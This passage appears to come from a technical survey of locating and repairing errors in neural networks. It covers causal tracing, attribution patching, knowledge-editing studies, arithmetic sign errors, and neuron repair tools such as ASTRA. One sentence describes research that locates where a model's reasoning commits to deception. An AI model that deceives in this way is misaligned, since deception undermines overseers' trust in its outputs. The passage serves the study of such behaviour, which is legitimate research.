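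Causal tracing belongs to the causal family. It starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". A second run adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", which makes the model lose the answer. Further runs keep the noise but restore the activations at one position and layer to their values from the clean run. The tracing effect is:

effect = P(correct answer, with noise and restoration) − P(correct answer, with noise)

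In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring the activations at one place brings the probability most of the way back, that place carries the information. In practice, researchers restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so the result is much less precise than a ranking of neurons.

*X-Edit* (2026) applies the same three runs to diagnostic errors by medical vision transformers and edits the layers whose restoration most raises the probability of the correct label. But here the clean run is one the network got wrong, so the method finds the layers that carry whatever evidence the network had for the correct label. These may differ from the layers that caused the error.

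Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Testing N components in this way takes N runs per prompt. Attribution patching estimates all N effects from a single backward pass:

estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) × gradient

This makes it a gradient method, closely related to Arachne's forward impact. In the small network, copying h2's value from P1 into F1 changes h2 from 2 to 1. The gradient of the margin with respect to h2 is −2, so the estimate is (1 − 2) × (−2) = 2, which is exact because h2 acts on the margin directly. The estimate can fail when later layers respond nonlinearly, for example by capping the effect.

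In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found two ways attribution patching can miss important components, and corrected for them. More recent work shows that the accuracy of attribution patching varies widely. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), gradient-based scores ranked groups of layers in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 in two models. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.09 between attribution patching and activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots.

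The estimation errors may be concentrated in a few components, which would let them be corrected with less computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, and it corrects the estimate by measuring a few effects exactly. Other recent remedies add a second-order term to the estimate (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) or change the rules of the backward pass (relevance patching, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

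### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

The best-known test of whether localisation helps to change a language model is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer carried the answer. They also used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one FFN, to edit the model to give a chosen false answer instead. They repeated the edit at nine layers and measured how much it raised the probability of the false answer.

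If a fact is best edited where it is located, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The table shows how much of the variation in editing success each piece of information explained.

| Information used to predict success | Share of variation explained |
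|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures slightly overstate the result. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variation was between the last layer and the rest, which left little else for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

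The tracing results helped most when the task closely resembled causal tracing, because the researchers trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the prompt. Even then, ignoring those results and editing an early or middle layer worked better.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a run carries the information, but not where a change would alter the answer, which is what editing requires. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the stream, much as raising the weight on h1 made up for h2 in the small network.

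The study has limits as evidence about fault localisation. Its edits turned correct answers into false ones, and it examined layers, not neurons.

### Replies and later tests

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that editing the parts of a model that causal tracing finds is often no better than updating the whole model. They argue that tracing looks for the wrong parts, favouring those that turn stored information into an answer. So they looked for the earlier layers that retrieve the information, in this case which sport an athlete plays, and trained only those.

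Edits to these layers held up better in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When tested with multiple-choice questions instead of the original prompts, the models gave the new answer more often than after edits based on other localisation methods, by over 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the old knowledge, compared with up to 63% after edits based on causal tracing. However, the advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers tried to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once.

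Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, are more sceptical. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, they used a probe to pick out the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction at those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of correction at random heads often did nothing. This looked like strong evidence that the probe had found the right heads.

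Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible correction for each set of heads. Random heads now worked about as well as the chosen ones, and as well as training the output weights of all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were each enough alone. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the correction was weak. The same could be true of other comparisons with random selection, including RepTran's, since a better search might achieve more with random weights.

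By 2026, the answer appeared to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing results with the success of edits in two models that fill in a text's words in any order. Across layers, tracing results and edit success were strongly correlated in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in the other (0.33), where edits worked over a wide range of layers.

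The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the wording of a prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing identified layers 16, 12 and 20 for three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. These are only examples, but they suggest that naming a single layer is too precise.

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as in *Moir* (2026), though the practical benefit can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers. Tracing had a larger advantage, 75.0% to 70.9%, on a stricter test of whether an edit carried over to related questions.

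### When the error is a long answer

An image classifier gives one answer, so an input either passes or fails. A language model may write 200 tokens and get only one wrong, but in a program, that one token can make every test fail. Many different answers can also be correct, so an output that differs from the reference answer isn't necessarily wrong.

This is a problem for spectrum-based methods. Suppose a neuron is active on a random 10% of tokens. The chance that it stays inactive throughout a 200-token answer is less than one in a billion. If an engineer treats each whole answer as one test, nearly every such neuron is active in all of them and gets a Tarantula score of 0.5. The engineer has to find the position of the mistake first and compare activations there.

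Teacher forcing is one way to find which tokens a language model gets wrong. An engineer gives the model the reference answer up to each token and checks what it would write next, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, use it to find mistakes in code. They count a reference token as failing if its score doesn't beat the strongest alternative by a set margin. This method requires a reference answer, and it may count a token as failing where the model would have written an equally good program in a different way.

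Another option is to score a longer stretch of text. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studies the sentence where a model's written reasoning commits to deception, and sums attribution patching scores over all the tokens in that sentence. This avoids choosing a single token, but the replacement activations have to come from a different sentence, whose tokens may play different roles.

### Wrong signs in mathematics

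In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied errors that occur at an exact point in a solution. When language models calculate a determinant or integrate by parts, they sometimes write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but do everything else correctly. In one example, one wrong sign changed the answer from 83 to 323. The researchers collected 3,253 cases, including both errors and correct solutions, from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured how much each layer pushed towards plus or minus.

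The push towards the written sign peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task. But the same few layers usually wrote the correct signs too, so finding where a model writes the sign doesn't explain why it was wrong. In Qwen-2.5-72B, some late layers always pushed towards minus, and another layer normally opposed them when the correct sign was plus. Errors occurred when that opposition was missing. A method that looks for neurons more active on failing inputs could easily miss this kind of error.

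The researchers then subtracted the direction in the stream that represents the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in the integration problems. In Phi-4, it changed almost none, although the layers that write the sign are just as late. Phi-4 spreads the decision over about 15 layers and makes it by a much wider margin. Across all the models and tasks, the share of errors that changed ranged from 4% to 93%.

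Even the successful interventions didn't repair the model, because subtracting the direction also turned correct minus signs into plus signs. An engineer would first need to know which signs were wrong. Probes may help with that. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) predicted from activations whether an answer to an addition problem was correct, with over 90% accuracy. But a probe detects errors without showing what caused them. According to *The Validation Gap* (2025), models compute arithmetic mainly in higher layers but check it in middle ones, so evidence of an error may not be in the layers where the error arose.

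Some errors have been repaired precisely. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 in some prompt formats but not in others. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that copying the layer 10 attention pattern from a format that works into one that fails corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. This case is unusually favourable because the model also produces a correct run of nearly the same problem.

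Other errors may have no faulty part to find. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that models make mistakes on tasks with many similar tokens because attention can't separate the tokens precisely enough. A formula based on this idea matched the measured error rates in several tasks. If the explanation is right, small errors accumulate over the whole calculation, and ranking neurons would be misleading.

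### Neurons that cause a mistake and neurons that can correct it

Code models provide a more direct test at the level of neurons. STAR, a repair tool in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025), looks for "buggy neurons" in FFNs. It scores neurons by both how much they contributed to the failure and how much updating them should help, then changes only the highest-ranked ones.

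Gu and colleagues questioned whether the neurons responsible for an error are the ones to change. They studied code that fails because a library has changed since the model was trained, for example when the model still passes a parameter that a newer release has removed. They ranked neurons by responsibility for the failure and again by ability to carry a correction. The top neurons in the two rankings had a Jaccard index of only 0.15 to 0.20, so two lists of 100 neurons would share about 26 to 33.

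Their own tool, ASTRA, scores a neuron by how much it contributes to the gap between the correct token and the one the model preferred. The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by the effect of its outgoing weights, so it closely resembles forward impact. In the small network, h1, h2 and h3 score 0, 4 and 2. Gu and colleagues reason that a neuron with a high score needs only a small change, but the absolute change needed depends on how active the neuron is, not on its current outgoing weights. Their evidence for smaller changes is based on size relative to the existing weights, which favours neurons whose weights are already large.

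ASTRA then calculates one change that corrects all the failing tokens together. After repair, 66.7% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 48.4% for STAR and 20.1% without repair. Most of the gain probably comes from the repair step, since removing the joint calculation worsened the results most. When the repair step was held constant, the neurons ASTRA chose worked significantly better than those chosen by gradients in three of six settings and about as well in the others. Changing the weights also altered the ranking of neurons, and after one round the new top list had a Jaccard index of 0.83 to 0.90 with the old one.

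### Are sparse features better units than neurons?

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active on both outdated function calls and French place names, changing its outgoing weights to correct the model's code may also affect how it handles the place names. Gu and colleagues found that ASTRA had little effect on unrelated code in the two larger models but more in the small one, where the same number of neurons made up a larger share of the network.

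Many researchers therefore prefer sparse features. They train a second, simpler network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions in activation space, drawn from a very long list. Ideally, each direction responds to a single concept. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that such features are better than neurons for analysing how models recall facts. It compares them with neurons chosen by a newer version of the knowledge neuron method. This evidence is about stored facts, however, and features that are easier to interpret aren't necessarily more responsible for an error.

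Features also depend on the second network, which can distort what it describes. The crosscoders that Minder and colleagues examined showed false differences between two models. The features also become outdated when the model is repaired, because they describe it as it was before the change. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), features learned from the original model became much less accurate as the number of edits grew, so the experiments used only one edited fact per model.

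A feature usually spreads over many neurons, so there is no single weight to correct. An engineer can weaken the feature while the model runs, but this requires extra code at every use. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examines whether training can build such a correction into the weights of agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. In five model families, the researchers compared training all layers with training only those that interventions had identified. Training only the identified layers involved far fewer parameters (3.3 million instead of 15 million in the Qwen model), but it was better in only some families. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting where it would do better before testing them on new families, and both failed.
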